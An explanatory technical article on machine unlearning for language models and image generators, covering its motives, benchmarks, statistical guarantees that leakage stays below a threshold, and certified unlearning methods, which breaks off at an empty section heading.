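# Risk-controlled machine unlearning: guarantees that forgetting meets a threshold and what they require

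## What machine unlearning is and what a guarantee of forgetting says

Machine unlearning is the part of machine learning concerned with making a trained model stop using or revealing chosen data. Most recent work is about large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions. What such a model learns is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no group of parameters corresponds neatly to one document. Unlearning is a research problem because nobody can find and delete a training paragraph in a language model the way a database administrator can find and delete a record.

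Risk-controlled unlearning adds a statistical claim to an unlearning attempt, for example that with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the system's answers to a stated kind of prompt reveal the forgotten material. What this claim means depends on several unstated choices.

### Why anyone asks a model to forget

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data too. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that this reading is still disputed, and that scrapping a whole model at one person's request would be extreme, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data. Unlearning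 is meant to offer an option between leaving the model unchanged and scrapping it.

Copyright is a second motive. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, report that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly using their articles without permission. They also cite a privacy case, in which Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, though a court later overturned the decision. The third motive is to prevent misuse, whoever holds rights in the data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests, but attackers get round the refusals with specially crafted prompts. The hope is that a model without the knowledge would have nothing to reveal.

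Training a new model from scratch without a document certainly removes that document's influence. But retraining discards all the earlier training effort, and many thousands of people might each ask for it, as Bogen and colleagues note. A developer could batch the requests, but deadlines limit how long anyone can wait. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) interpret the GDPR as allowing thirty days per request, so a developer who receives two requests 31 days apart has to handle them one after the other.

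*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called SISA that achieves the same result with less retraining. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a small model on each and combines their outputs. When someone requests a deletion, the developer retrains only the small model whose shard held the data. But the system must be built this way from the start, and Bogen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example of a large model that nobody can convert afterwards.

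### The basic terms and the common methods

The forget set is the data whose influence or content the model should lose, or a set of questions about that data. The retain set is the data or questions on which the model should keep its performance. The retrained model is trained from scratch without the forget set, to show what a model would be like if it had never seen that data.

Exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically the same as a retrained one. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different parameters. Unlearning and retraining must therefore be able to produce the same models with the same probabilities. Approximate unlearning tolerates some difference from retraining, either in the parameters or in the behaviour. Some approximate methods have a proof that the difference stays within a stated limit, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*,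 call certified unlearning. Such proofs come mostly from work on classifiers and do not carry over easily to models that generate text.

All these definitions assume that someone can list the forget set. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) observe in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that a person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song rarely knows which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data the model learned the lyrics from.

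The simplest approximate method for language models is gradient ascent. It reverses the direction of ordinary training, adjusting the parameters step by step so that the text in the forget set becomes less probable rather than more. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) applied it to models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and reported little or no loss of general ability.

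Gradient ascent worked less well in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, because the push against a text does not weaken once the text is already improbable. The paper's alternative, negative preference optimization, treats each item in the forget set as a bad answer with no good answer to pair it with, and compares the item's current probability with its probability under the original model. The push weakens as the current probability falls below the original one. The model can still collapse, but in the paper's analysis it moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

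The term "unlearning" also covers quite different methods. Li and colleagues disturb the model's internal activations on hazardous text while keeping them near their original values on harmless text. Other researchers train the model to reply "I don't know", or leave it unchanged and filter its output.

### Three aims under one word

The first aim is to remove the influence of particular data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for this. In their example, a developer trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now unlearn them. The model might fail every question in that collection and still be good at mathematics because it was trained on the solutions. It may keep that skill if a model retrained without the solutions would be as good, but otherwise unlearning should remove it.

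A second aim of unlearning is to remove knowledge, whatever its source. A request to forget the novelist Stephen King doesn't specify any documents, so somebody has to decide whether it covers his biography, his plots, quotations from his books or the film adaptations. Without a list of documents to exclude, developers also can't retrain a model for comparison.

The third aim is only to prevent the output. A filter that blocks every mention of King may achieve this fully without removing any information from the model.

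Removing data's influence from a model and preventing the model from producing similar content are different aims, and achieving one does not ensure the other. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could remove every in-copyright picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data and the retrained generator might still draw him, using what it learned from the remaining data. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to contain some information about what he looks like, so a system that includes the filter has not forgotten him.

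Yoon, Jun and No may be right about the word, but researchers use it for all three aims, so readers need to check which aim a guarantee serves. A limit on the share of answers that leak directly addresses the third aim. It addresses the second only to the extent that the test prompts would have drawn out the knowledge, and it doesn't help with the first unless someone knows how the retrained model would have answered.

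The best-known benchmarks differ in the same way. *TOFU*, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), is closest to the first aim. They used the language model GPT-4 to create 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained a model further on this material. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors are fictional, nothing else in the training data mentions them, and it is easy to make a reference model trained without the forget set. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model with this reference, using the probabilities that each assigns to true and false answers.

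MUSE tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria: no verbatim copying, no knowledge of the content, no sign that the data was in the training set, preserved performance on the retain set, stable results as forget sets grow, and stable results over successive requests. It measures copying and knowledge by the overlap between the model's words and the true text, where lower is better. To check for signs that the data was in the training set, it compares the model with a retrained one. Of the eight methods tested, only one avoided severe leakage of whether the data had been in the training set.

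RWKU and WMDP test forgetting without a retrained model. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets knowledge about 200 famous people, supplies no forget set of documents, and has 13,131 probes, more than half of them adversarial (designed to elicit that knowledge). WMDP has about 4,000 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover material that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. WMDP measures forgetting by accuracy, which is about 25% for a model that guesses.

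### The parts of a guarantee

The guarantee "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of answers to prompts of this kind leak" has a definite meaning only once five things are specified.

Identifying a "leak" requires a test that can decide whether any given answer reveals forgotten material. The test assigns each answer a number called the loss, here 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. "Prompts of this kind" refers to a population, which consists of all the prompts the claim covers, their relative frequencies, and how the system produces answers to them. The risk is the average loss over the population, which equals the leakage rate when the loss is 0 or 1. The 1% is α, the highest leakage rate the guarantee permits.

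The 95% confidence level means that if developers repeated the procedure many times, each time with a new sample, they would state a false limit in at most one case in twenty. It is not the chance that a given answer is safe. Developers can't examine the whole population, so they examine a sample called the calibration set, made up of examples not used in training or tuning. By chance, this sample can make a system appear to leak less than it does. The permitted chance of being misled in this way is δ, here 5%, and the confidence level is 1 − δ.

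The fifth part is the system itself: these parameters, this way of choosing words, this filter if there is one.

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on each part. A hospital has trained a language model on its correspondence and must make it forget the records of 300 former patients. After unlearning, a team randomly selects 2,000 questions of the kind staff ask about these patients, takes one answer from the model to each, and counts an answer as a leak if it names the patient's diagnosis. Eight answers (0.4%) are leaks, which is few enough to support the sentence above. The next section gives the calculation.

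If the team changes only the test for a leak, so that it also counts answers naming a drug from which anyone could guess the diagnosis, the same 2,000 answers might contain 50 leaks, or 2.5%. The claim would then fail even though the model has not changed.

If the team keeps the first test but changes the population to questions from relatives, who know some of the details and include them in the prompt, the relatives have no guarantee, because the eight leaks were counted on different questions. The 1% is also an average over questions. If the questions are spread evenly over the 300 patients, a system that always revealed the diagnoses of three patients and never anyone else's would satisfy it without protecting those three.

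If α is 0.1% instead of 1%, eight leaks in 2,000 answers are too many. At 5,000 such answers a day, a 0.1% limit allows an average of five leaks a day, while a 1% limit allows fifty. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% leaves the permitted leakage rate unchanged but reduces the accepted chance that a lucky sample has misled the team. With α at 1%, eight leaks are few enough to meet this stricter requirement too. If the team tested the model behind a filter and the hospital then gives its researchers direct access to the model, the guarantee doesn't cover their use because it applies only to the filtered system.

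A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would satisfy any α but be useless to the hospital. A sensible guarantee therefore sets a second limit, γ, on the failure rate for retained questions. Xu and colleagues include limits of both kinds in their definition of success and add a limit on changes to unrelated behaviour. They also want each score to have a named evaluator, a reference, a sampling budget and an estimate of uncertainty, and the thresholds to be fixed before anyone judges the result.

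An ordinary benchmark score is a much weaker statement than a guarantee. It is an average over a fixed list of questions, often with no margin of error. Jang and colleagues, for instance, average over five random samples of the text to forget and give no standard deviation, though they list the individual runs in an appendix. Accuracy on a fixed list is still a common measure. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) assesses forgetting by accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP. If a method lowered that accuracy to 26%, a reader would learn from the figure how the model did on those questions in that format, but not how much the figure would change with another set of similar questions, or what figure would have counted as failure.

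Error bars would fix the first of these faults but not the second. TOFU comes closer to a guarantee because it measures forgetting with a statistical test, but a test that finds no difference from the reference model may have used too few questions to detect one. A guarantee that limits the leakage rate instead requires evidence that the rate is below the limit. Even if the hospital's team had checked fifty answers and found no leaks, it would not have had enough evidence for the 1% claim.

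## How test results become a bound on the leakage rate

Fifty clean answers are too few because a leaky system can easily produce them. Suppose the hospital's model leaks on exactly 1% of staff questions. Each answer is then clean with probability 0.99, and fifty independent answers are all clean with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Fifty clean answers are therefore weak evidence that the real rate is below 1%. To support a limit, the team has to show that a system that leaked too much would do this well on the test with probability at most δ.

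### Counting leaks

Suppose the team draws n forget prompts independently from the population, takes one answer to each and marks whether it leaks. The number of leaks follows a binomial distribution, so if the true leakage rate were α, the chance of finding no leaks would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, the team needs to find no leaks in 299 answers, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

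The test needs more prompts if the sample contains leaks. If the team finds one leak, it has to add the chance of one leak to the chance of none, and it needs 473 prompts to bring the sum down to 5%. With two leaks, it needs 628.

The general method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For a sample with k leaks, the team rules out every leakage rate at which k or fewer leaks would occur with probability below δ. The highest remaining rate is the upper bound. The true rate can lie above the bound only if the team has wrongly ruled it out, which happens in at most a fraction δ of samples. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

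For the hospital's eight leaks in 2,000 answers, the upper bound on the leakage rate at 95% confidence is 0.72%. If the true rate were at the 1% limit, only 0.2% of such samples would contain eight leaks or fewer. This probability is the p-value, and because it is below 1%, the claim that the rate is under the limit also holds at 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, the sample could have contained at most twelve leaks and still supported the claim.

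### Losses between 0 and 1

The binomial distribution applies only if every answer is either a leak or not. A team might prefer a graded loss, such as 0.3 for an answer that reveals the hospital ward but not the diagnosis. Hoeffding's inequality covers any independent losses between 0 and 1. The chance that the average of n sampled losses falls below the true average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) turns this bound into a p-value, which is e^(−2n(α − r)²) when the sample average r is below α.

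This generality requires many more test prompts. With no leaks the condition is e^(−2nα²) ≤ δ, so a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes 14,979 prompts, fifty times as many as the exact bound requires. For the hospital's 2,000 answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.1%, so the team could not make its claim. The inequality has to hold for every distribution of losses, including one in which half the answers leak and sample averages vary most. Averages vary much less when leaks are rare, but the formula does not account for this. The gap widens as the limit tightens. At a limit of 0.1%, the exact bound requires 2,995 clean answers, while Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly 1.5 million.

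Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use a sharper p-value for losses between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. It is the smaller of two quantities. One is e^(−nh), where

h = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)),

with r replaced by α if the sample average exceeds the limit. The other is the number e, about 2.72, times the binomial probability of nr or fewer leaks at the rate α, with nr rounded up to a whole number. With no leaks the first quantity reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, so 299 prompts suffice again. For eight leaks in 2,000 answers the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is about 0.5%, against 0.2% for the exact calculation and 87% for the simple Hoeffding formula. All three are valid, but a team that uses the simple formula would throw away a claim that its data support.

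### Independent prompts and untouched data

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Suppose the team instead picks 30 patients at random and asks ten questions about each. It has 300 answers, one more than it needs, but the ten answers about one patient may all leak or all be clean. A model that leaks everything about 5% of the patients and nothing about the rest has a leakage rate of 5%. There is about a one in five chance that the sample includes none of the exposed patients, and the team would then certify a 1% limit for a model that leaks at five times that rate. This error would occur about four times as often as δ permits.

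The calibration prompts also have to be new to the system. If the team reads the eight leaked answers, adds a filter rule for each and asks the same 2,000 questions again, it will find no leaks, even if the filter fails on other questions. Using fresh prompts for every attempt doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that leaks at a rate just over 1% still passes a test of 299 prompts about 5% of the time. If the team tests ten such models, each on its own sample, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

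### Setting a threshold by split conformal prediction

Often the team needs to set a threshold rather than test a finished system. Split conformal prediction is a simple way to set one from calibration data. Its original purpose is to produce a set of possible labels that contains the true label with, for example, 90% probability.

Angelopoulos and Bates explain it with a program that classifies images by giving each possible label a probability, which may be badly wrong. The team first computes a score for every calibration image, equal to one minus the probability the program gave to the true label, so a high score means a bad mistake. The team then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score whose rank is the target times n + 1, rounded up, where n is the number of calibration images. With 99 images and a 90% target, that is the 90th smallest score. For a new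 image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the 99 calibration images and the new one would not change their joint distribution. If no two scores are equal, the score of the new image's true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90 in 100. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and independent draws from one population always satisfy it.

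The sets have 90% coverage even if the classifier is bad, but then they are too large to be useful. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach 90% coverage.

The same steps can set the hospital's filter if its strictness is adjustable. Each forget prompt's score is the lowest strictness at which the filter stops the leak, or zero if the answer doesn't leak. The team scores 99 prompts and sets the strictness to the highest score. A new prompt can leak only if its score is higher than all 99, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 100. This gives the team a 1% limit with about a third of the 299 prompts that the exact bound needed.

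### What a marginal guarantee leaves open

The saving comes from a weaker claim. The 1% is a marginal guarantee, which means it applies to an average over every calibration set the team might have drawn, as well as over new prompts. But the team draws only one calibration set and then uses the resulting filter for months.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of true coverage across calibration sets when scores have no ties. With 99 calibration points and a 90% target, it is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. True coverage falls below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. They consider about 1,000 calibration points enough for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

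The problem is worse for the hospital's filter because its limit is so close to zero. The true leakage rate exceeds 1% if all 99 scores lie in the lowest 99% of the population's scores. With continuous scores, the chance of this is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. So the procedure keeps the leakage rate within 1% on average, but more than a third of the teams that follow it will run a filter that exceeds the limit. To reduce this chance to 5%, a team again needs 299 prompts, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

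In a high-probability guarantee, α limits the leakage rate on future prompts, and δ limits the chance that an unlucky calibration sample causes that limit to be exceeded. A marginal guarantee gives a single limit on the leakage rate averaged over both calibration samples and future prompts. That average may be what matters for a service that many hospitals calibrate separately, but a single hospital has more use for the high-probability guarantee. The main guarantee in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) is marginal, so its percentage is not a confidence level.

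Both kinds still limit only an average over prompts, so neither protects every patient. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, in general, no method can ensure coverage for every possible input. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

### Risk control with one ordered threshold

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed labels to any bounded loss. With a loss of 0 or 1, the team picks the least strict setting at which

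(number of leaks + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen prompt as a leak. With 2,000 prompts and a limit of 1%, the team can accept up to 19 leaks, compared with 12 under the exact bound at 95% confidence. Conformal risk control allows more leaks because it bounds only the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, without the 95% confidence guarantee.

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version, and the proof shows why the method needs a loss that never rises on any prompt as the setting gets stricter. If the team could see the next prompt together with the n calibration prompts, it could choose the least strict setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 was at most α. Because the prompts are exchangeable, the next prompt's expected loss at that setting would also be at most α. The team can't see the next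 prompt, so its actual rule assumes the worst about that prompt's loss and chooses a setting at least as strict. With a loss that never rises with strictness, the expected loss at this setting is also at most α.

A loss is called monotone if it never rises as strictness increases. The hospital's filter has a monotone loss if every answer it blocks at one strictness stays blocked at any higher strictness. It is doubtful that the loss is also monotone in the strength of an unlearning method. More training against one patient's record may change the model's answers about another patient in either direction, so a stronger setting can leak where a weaker one didn't.

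Risk-controlling prediction sets also use an ordered scale of strictness, but give a high-probability guarantee. The procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting, then picks the least strict setting for which the bound is below α there and at every stricter setting. Checking many settings does not raise the chance of picking an unsafe one, whose risk exceeds α, above δ. The procedure can pick an unsafe setting only if the bound at the strictest unsafe setting is falsely low, which happens with probability at most δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the method works only if the settings differ in a single parameter and the risk is monotone in it.

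### Testing many settings at once

An unlearning team usually has to choose a method, a learning rate and a number of training steps together, and these combinations have no natural order from lax to strict. Learn then Test doesn't require such an order. For each combination, the team uses the calibration data to compute a p-value for the null hypothesis that the combination's risk exceeds α. If the p-value is small enough, the team rejects the hypothesis, which certifies the combination.

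When a team tests many settings, the cutoff for each has to be stricter than δ. If twenty settings all break the limit and each is tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck, assuming independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings, so each of the twenty must pass at 0.25%. If no prompt leaks, this means 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, which raises the number of prompts needed from 299 to 597. That number grows slowly as settings are added, reaching 986 for a thousand settings.

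Each unsafe setting has at most a 0.25% chance of passing, so the chance that any unsafe setting among the twenty passes is at most 5%. This holds even if the tests depend on each other, so the team can use the same 597 prompts for every setting. With 95% confidence, every certified setting meets the limit. The team can therefore pick whichever certified setting works best on the retain set, and can use the same data to decide. If no setting passes, the team certifies none, but some settings may still meet the limit, because the sample may have been too small to show it.

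Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe ways to avoid the full correction. In fixed-sequence testing, the team orders the settings from most to least promising before it looks at the calibration data. It then tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. An unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ. With a good order, 299 prompts without leaks would be enough for any number of settings. But if the first setting fails, the test ends with nothing certified. To reduce this risk, the team can start at several places in the sequence and divide δ among the starting points. In sequential graphical testing, a more elaborate scheme, the team reallocates the share of δ from each setting that passes to neighbouring settings.

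Learn then Test can control several risks at once, so a team can test both limits, α and γ. The null hypothesis for a setting is then "the leakage rate exceeds α or the failure rate on retained questions exceeds γ". The team computes a p-value for each part and uses the larger. If the setting violates either limit, the p-value for that limit falls below the rejection threshold with probability at most δ, so the larger p-value does too. Adding the second limit therefore requires retained prompts, but no further division of δ.

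In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) propose that developers certify, for example, that a deployed system emits a user's private information with a probability of at most 1%. They suggest Learn then Test as a way to obtain such certificates, but acknowledge that calibration data may stop being representative once attackers probe the system.

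The table below lists what each method requires in addition to calibration data that the team has not used for training or tuning. The last column gives the number of leak-free prompts needed for a 1% limit on the leakage rate. These numbers are for 95% confidence, except in the row for conformal risk control, whose guarantee is marginal.

| Method | Loss | Prompts | Settings | Leak-free prompts |
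|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 0 or 1 | independent | one | 299 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | from 0 to 1 | independent | one | 14,979 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value | from 0 to 1 | independent | one | 299 |
| Conformal risk control | bounded, monotone for every prompt | exchangeable | one ordered scale | 99 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, with the exact bound | 0 or 1, risk monotone | independent | one ordered scale | 299 |
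| Learn then Test, with the exact p-value and Bonferroni correction | 0 or 1 | independent | twenty, in any order | 597 |

Learn then Test and risk-controlling prediction sets also work with graded losses if the team replaces the exact calculation with one of the other bounds.

### Conf-Gen and generated outputs

The original methods mostly concern programs that choose among known labels. A generative model may produce any text or picture, often with no single correct answer for comparison. Conf-Gen, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, adapts conformal risk control to such models. The model produces a sequence of outputs for each input. A selection function with adjustable strictness picks what the user receives, and an admissibility function scores the result, with higher scores for better results. For leaks, the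 score could be one minus the loss. People can assign the scores by hand, provided they judge every output that the selection function might pick on the calibration inputs.

Conformal risk control requires monotonicity, meaning that a stricter setting never makes the result worse for any input. Conf-Gen's main theoretical change is to weaken this requirement. A stricter setting may make the result worse for some inputs, as long as it never worsens the expected result for the next input, conditional on the two settings that the proof compares. Improvement on average over all inputs isn't enough, because one of those two settings is hypothetical and depends on the next input. A team can rarely verify the weaker condition from data, so it has to argue that stricter settings rarely make results worse.

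In the experiment closest to unlearning, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues took prompts for which the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 reproduces a training image almost exactly. A language model altered each prompt step by step, beginning with the words that contributed most to the copying, and the generator produced an image for each version. The selection function returns the first image for which an internal measure of memorisation is low enough. Ten people then judged whether each image was a copy, similar but not a copy, or unrelated. The guarantee sets a lower limit on the expected share of judges who see no copy.

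On test images, this share followed the target closely, and the system did not achieve this merely by returning unrelated pictures. But the evidence is weak because only 52 images remained after the team removed dead links and duplicates. With 26 used for calibration and 26 for testing, a single test image can move the average by almost 4 percentage points. The small calibration set also limits the guarantee. Even if no judge saw a copy in any calibration picture, 26 images would support a target of at most 26/27, or 96.3%. Keeping copies to 1% would require at least 99 calibration images. The monotonicity condition is also an assumption here, since a heavily altered prompt may occasionally bring back a closer copy than a lightly altered one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues consider this unlikely and do not test the condition directly.

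The plain-language summary of *Conf-Gen* on the conference's website says that the generated picture avoids reproducing a training image with a probability the user specifies. As applied in the experiment, the theorem instead limits the expected share of judges who see a copy. If four of ten judges see a copy in every picture, that share is 40%, but this doesn't mean that 60% of the pictures are free of copying. The guarantee is also marginal. The method never changes the generator's parameters, so it prevents an output without removing anything from the model.

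Conf-Gen also needs a strictest setting that always meets the target. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that a developer can always create one by letting the system abstain and counting abstention as a success. Since a system that always abstained would then satisfy the guarantee, they also report how useful the outputs are. One test used 2,000 trivia questions for calibration and aimed to produce a list of up to twenty answers to each question, with at least one correct. Conf-Gen produced shorter lists than an earlier conformal method for targets up to 84%. For targets of 85% and above, it found no usable threshold and returned lists of the maximum length.

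Sometimes a developer has to change the definition of success to satisfy the theorem. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used Conf-Gen to select a smaller group of trees from a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote on a label. They wanted to guarantee a correct vote, but adding trees can turn a correct vote into a wrong one, which violates even the weaker form of the monotonicity condition. They instead guaranteed that at least 30 of the selected trees are right, since the number of correct trees can't fall as the group grows. This ensures a correct majority only if the group has no more than 59 trees.

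## Two definitions of success: closeness to a retrained model and limits on outputs

Most of the theory of unlearning counts it as successful when the resulting model resembles one retrained without the forget set. A limit on the leakage rate doesn't require this resemblance, so a model can meet the limit and still differ from a retrained one. For example, a hospital model that refuses every question about the 300 former patients never leaks a diagnosis, so it meets any such limit. But nothing in its training would make a retrained model single out those 300 names, so an observer could easily tell the two models apart.

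### Indistinguishability from a retrained model

Let U be the model that unlearning produces and R the model that retraining produces, both of which depend partly on chance. Unlearning is (ε, ζ)-indistinguishable from retraining if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ S) + ζ, and

Pr(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U ∈ S) + ζ.

In exact unlearning, ε and ζ are both zero. A small ε allows the probabilities to differ by a small factor, and ζ allows for rare outcomes that exceed that factor. Most papers write δ for ζ, but this δ is unrelated to the chance that a team draws the wrong conclusion from an unlucky calibration sample.

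If an observer has to guess whether a model came from unlearning or retraining, S can be the set of models for which the observer guesses "unlearning". If this guess is wrong for 5% of retrained models and ζ is negligible, the observer can correctly identify at most e^ε × 5% of unlearned models. This limit is 13.6% for ε = 1 and 5.5% for ε = 0.1. For ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the definition would allow the observer to identify every unlearned model.

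Guo, Goldstein and colleagues proposed the definition, which they called certified removal, in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019). They adapted it from differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the probabilities of an algorithm's results. A differentially private model satisfies the definition without any unlearning, but most such models lose a good deal of accuracy.

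Guo and colleagues also considered and rejected a simpler requirement, that the unlearned parameters be close to the retrained ones. They described a linear model in which each training example affects one weight, and that weight is zero unless the model was trained on the example. Shrinking the weight almost to zero brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight is not exactly zero knows the example was used. For this reason, certified methods generally add random noise.

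### How certified methods work

*Certified Data Removal* gives a method for linear models such as logistic regression, whose regularised training loss has a single lowest point. Deleting an example moves that point. The method estimates the new position with one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the old position. The estimate is slightly off, so the loss still has some slope there, and the direction of that slope could reveal something about the deleted example. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, the remaining slope is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.

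To hide the remaining slope, the developer must add a random term to the loss during the original training. An observer who doesn't know this term cannot tell whether a given slope comes from it or from a deletion. With Gaussian noise, ε = 1 and ζ = 10⁻⁵ require noise about five times as large as the bound on the slope. That bound grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so the same noise covers only a limited number before the developer must retrain.

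A neural network's loss has many low points, so the proof no longer applies. Certificates for such models are rare. Zhang and colleagues count 98 papers on approximate unlearning without a formal guarantee, 14 with a guarantee for convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses and 11 with a guarantee for other losses. Many methods in the last group still need the loss to be smooth or to curve upwards in every direction around the solution, and modern networks may satisfy neither condition.

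*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) removed these assumptions. In one version of the method, the developer first scales the model's parameter vector down to length C₀ if it is longer, then trains for T further steps on the retain set alone. In each step, the developer scales the gradient (the direction in which the loss increases fastest) down to length C₁ if it is longer, moves the parameters against it at learning rate η, and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every parameter.

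The proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a retrained model. After the initial scaling, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Each step can add at most 2ηC₁ to the gap, because both runs follow gradients of limited length. The noise has to be large enough to hide the gap that results, and a sufficient amount is

σ² = 9 ln(1/ζ) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T).

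The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, so the method works for any network. But it requires a lot of noise. At ε = 1 and ζ = 10⁻⁵, the total noise over all T steps has a standard deviation of about ten times C₀ + ηC₁T in each parameter, while the whole parameter vector starts with a length of at most C₀. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter, more complicated formula in practice. Adding steps reduces the noise needed per step only up to T = C₀/(ηC₁), after which each step needs more noise.

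The model R in this proof is a retrained model that has gone through the same scaling, noise and further training as the unlearned model. Since R was never trained on the forget set, the comparison still shows that unlearning has removed the data's influence. It doesn't show that the unlearned model performs well, because the noise may have ruined both models equally.

This happened when Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further training steps without noise did not restore it.

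They argue that the proof makes such losses hard to avoid. It covers any two starting points of limited length, so one of them may be a network with random parameters. Suppose unlearning from the trained model gives a poor result only 1% of the time. At ε = 1 with a negligible ζ, the same steps from random parameters would give a poor result at most about 2.7% of the time, so they would be a way to train a good model from scratch. A method with this worst-case guarantee therefore can't both preserve accuracy and be much faster than retraining.

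Dolgova and Stich divide the parameters into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which leaves the variance the same but disturbs fewer parameters in each step. They also replace the worst-case gap of 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. To get this estimate, they trained ten pairs of models, with and without a deletion, using the same random seeds and data order within each pair.

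The estimate makes the noise much smaller, but the certificate then depends on it. An eleventh pair would have a 1 in 11 chance of being further apart than all ten, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, so the estimate is weak support for a certificate with ζ set at 10⁻⁵. Dolgova and Stich therefore present the guarantee as conditional on the chosen distance, and show how to recalculate ε for a finished run if the distance turns out to be too small. Ten pairs of training runs also take far more computing time than one retraining, so the method saves time only if the developer can use the same estimate for many requests.

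These changes give much better results. In an experiment that deleted one class from CIFAR-10, the unlearned model misclassified every forgotten image and reached 83.4% accuracy on test images, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes, not counting the calibration runs, while retraining took 46 minutes. Some methods without a certificate kept higher accuracy.

Dolgova and Stich tested only small models and acknowledge that certified methods remain hard to scale to very large ones. Their largest model, ResNet-18, is an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, while current language models have billions.

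*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) checks a second version of the method by Koloskova and colleagues, which limits the length of the whole parameter vector after every step. The audit converts detectable traces of the forget set into a lower bound on the true ε. On CIFAR-100, this lower bound was zero for certificates with ε = 1, 10 and 100,000. That is consistent with all three certificates, although ε = 100,000 is practically no guarantee. Either the proof greatly overstates how much information remains, or the audit was too weak to find it.

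### What happens when a computer runs the method

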